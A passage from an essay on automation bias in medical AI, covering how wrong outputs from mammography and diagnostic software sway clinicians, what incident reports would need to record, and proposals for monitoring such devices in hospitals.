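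The format of the output also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists diagnoses from GPT-4 in three formats. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses in 25% to 31% of cases when the diagnosis appeared alone, about 30% when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% when it headed a list of five possibilities. Some of them would have made the same mistake unaided, so these percentages do not measure automation bias. But they are a good reason for a report to include the screen as the clinician saw it.

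### From a test set to a hospital

An experiment can estimate how much a wrong output affects a decision, but not how often clinicians meet wrong outputs at work. Both are necessary to estimate the number of extra errors:

extra errors = decisions × share with wrong advice × automation bias

The hypothetical mammography product fails to mark 10 of every 100 cancers. It would leave 100 of 1,000 cancers unmarked, and a bias of 32 percentage points would lead to 32 extra misses. If the product failed to mark only 5 of every 100, the bias would lead to 16 extra misses. Neither figure allows for cancers that radiologists find because the software marked them.

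Researchers include many wrong outputs in their test sets because otherwise they would need thousands of cases. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of 20 normal mammograms. Readers who see that many errors may be more wary than readers in a hospital where the software is nearly always right. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to good performance might overlook a change after a software update. The bias in practice could therefore be larger or smaller than the experimental figure.

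Experiments with written or simulated cases provide even less evidence about harm, because no patient goes untreated and no second reader or later test can catch the mistake. Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025) argue in *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* that laboratory findings often fail to carry over to practice because clinicians at work face time pressure and distractions.

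### What a report would need to contain

A report could supply much of the missing evidence about an individual case by including the six items below. The entries are invented for the missed-tumour example.

| Information | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Output as displayed | No marks on any view | What the radiologist could have relied on |
| Software version and settings | Version 3.1, normal mode | Whether the company can reproduce the miss |
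| Judgement before seeing the output | "Faint density, consider recall" | Whether she changed her mind |
| Other information available | Last year's mammogram, with no density | Whether anything contradicted the output |
| Action taken | Reported as clear | Whether her decision agreed with the output |
| Timed log | Reading saved 10:02, output opened 10:03, report signed 10:04 | Whether she formed her judgement first |

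The company could use the software version, the settings and the original image to establish whether a defect or an algorithm error had caused the missing mark. According to the other entries, the radiologist noticed the density, had an earlier image suggesting that it was new, saw that the software had marked nothing, and cleared the patient a minute later. That would be strong evidence of automation bias whether the company found a defect or an algorithm error.

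If the clinician saved a reading of "clear" before seeing the product's marks, the missing mark probably made no difference to her decision. But if the product displays its marks as soon as the image opens, there is no earlier reading to save, and an investigator would have to rely on her memory.

A clinician who switches from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing an AI recommendation may not have been following it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 mistakes and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the correct first diagnosis, so at most 13 could be cases of following wrong advice. If a report left out the AI's output, readers could not tell these two groups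 apart.

The software may also influence the first reading. A radiologist who knows that a program will check the image after her may search it less thoroughly and save a reading of "clear", missing a density she would otherwise have found. The log might show that she read the image unusually quickly, but that could be because it looked easy.

### Who would collect it, and at what cost

Departments could collect some of this evidence without new regulation. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and to write one line whenever they overrule the AI or change their reading to match it. After a year, a department would have a record of where the tool fails on its own patients. This takes little effort, but it depends on radiologists noticing that the software has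 swayed them, and Pesapane describes automation bias as invisible from the inside.

Software could solve part of that problem by hiding its output until the radiologist saves a reading. The extra step would take time for every patient, including the great majority with nothing wrong. A lawyer could also use the saved reading as evidence if, for example, it notes a density and the final report says "clear". Some clinicians might protect themselves by keeping their first readings vague.

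In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, Elnaeem (2026) recommends that sonographers document when and how AI contributed to an examination, and that ultrasound departments recheck automated measurements when the software version changes. These records would help an investigator reconstruct the software's output, but they might not include what the sonographer thought before seeing it.

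Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. This would help estimate how often the software is wrong, which the experiments can't show, and radiologists would not have to record anything extra. But finding enough cases with known outcomes is difficult. If a hospital collected 50 cancers and the software marked 45, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from roughly 79% to 96%. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 85% after an update could easily go unnoticed.

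Wekenborg and colleagues propose studying clinicians directly, with smartwatches, short questionnaires and video observation. They acknowledge that questionnaires interrupt work, that some devices raise privacy concerns and that better ones are expensive. Their toolkit could show that a doctor was tired or trusted the system, which might help explain why she accepted its answer, but someone would still have to establish that the answer was wrong.

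In 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. The request, which did not oblige anyone to collect data, followed an advisory committee meeting in November 2024. Its topics included data sources, events that should trigger a response, and the interaction between people and AI, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

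If only a fall in the software's accuracy triggers a review, automation bias will not trigger one, because radiologists can defer too much to a product that performs as labelled. The quarterly updates that Babic and colleagues propose have a similar gap.

Hospitals worry about the cost of monitoring. The American Hospital Association represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations. Its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asks the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices, fit new requirements into existing rules and address shortages of infrastructure and resources, according to the trade magazine 24x7. These requests are reasonable, since a small hospital may have nobody to run a monitoring programme. But if regulators count a device as lower-risk because a clinician checks its output, monitoring could leave out products whose safety depends on that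 check.

A hospital could measure the bias by hiding the output for randomly chosen patients, as the Madrid researchers did in simulation. Those patients would lose the software's help, which in the ear study accompanied about eight corrected mistakes for every new one. The hospital could keep that help by delaying the output until the clinician has saved a reading, although she would still know that the software was going to check her work. The saved reading would reach MAUDE only if the hospital and the manufacturer both passed it on.
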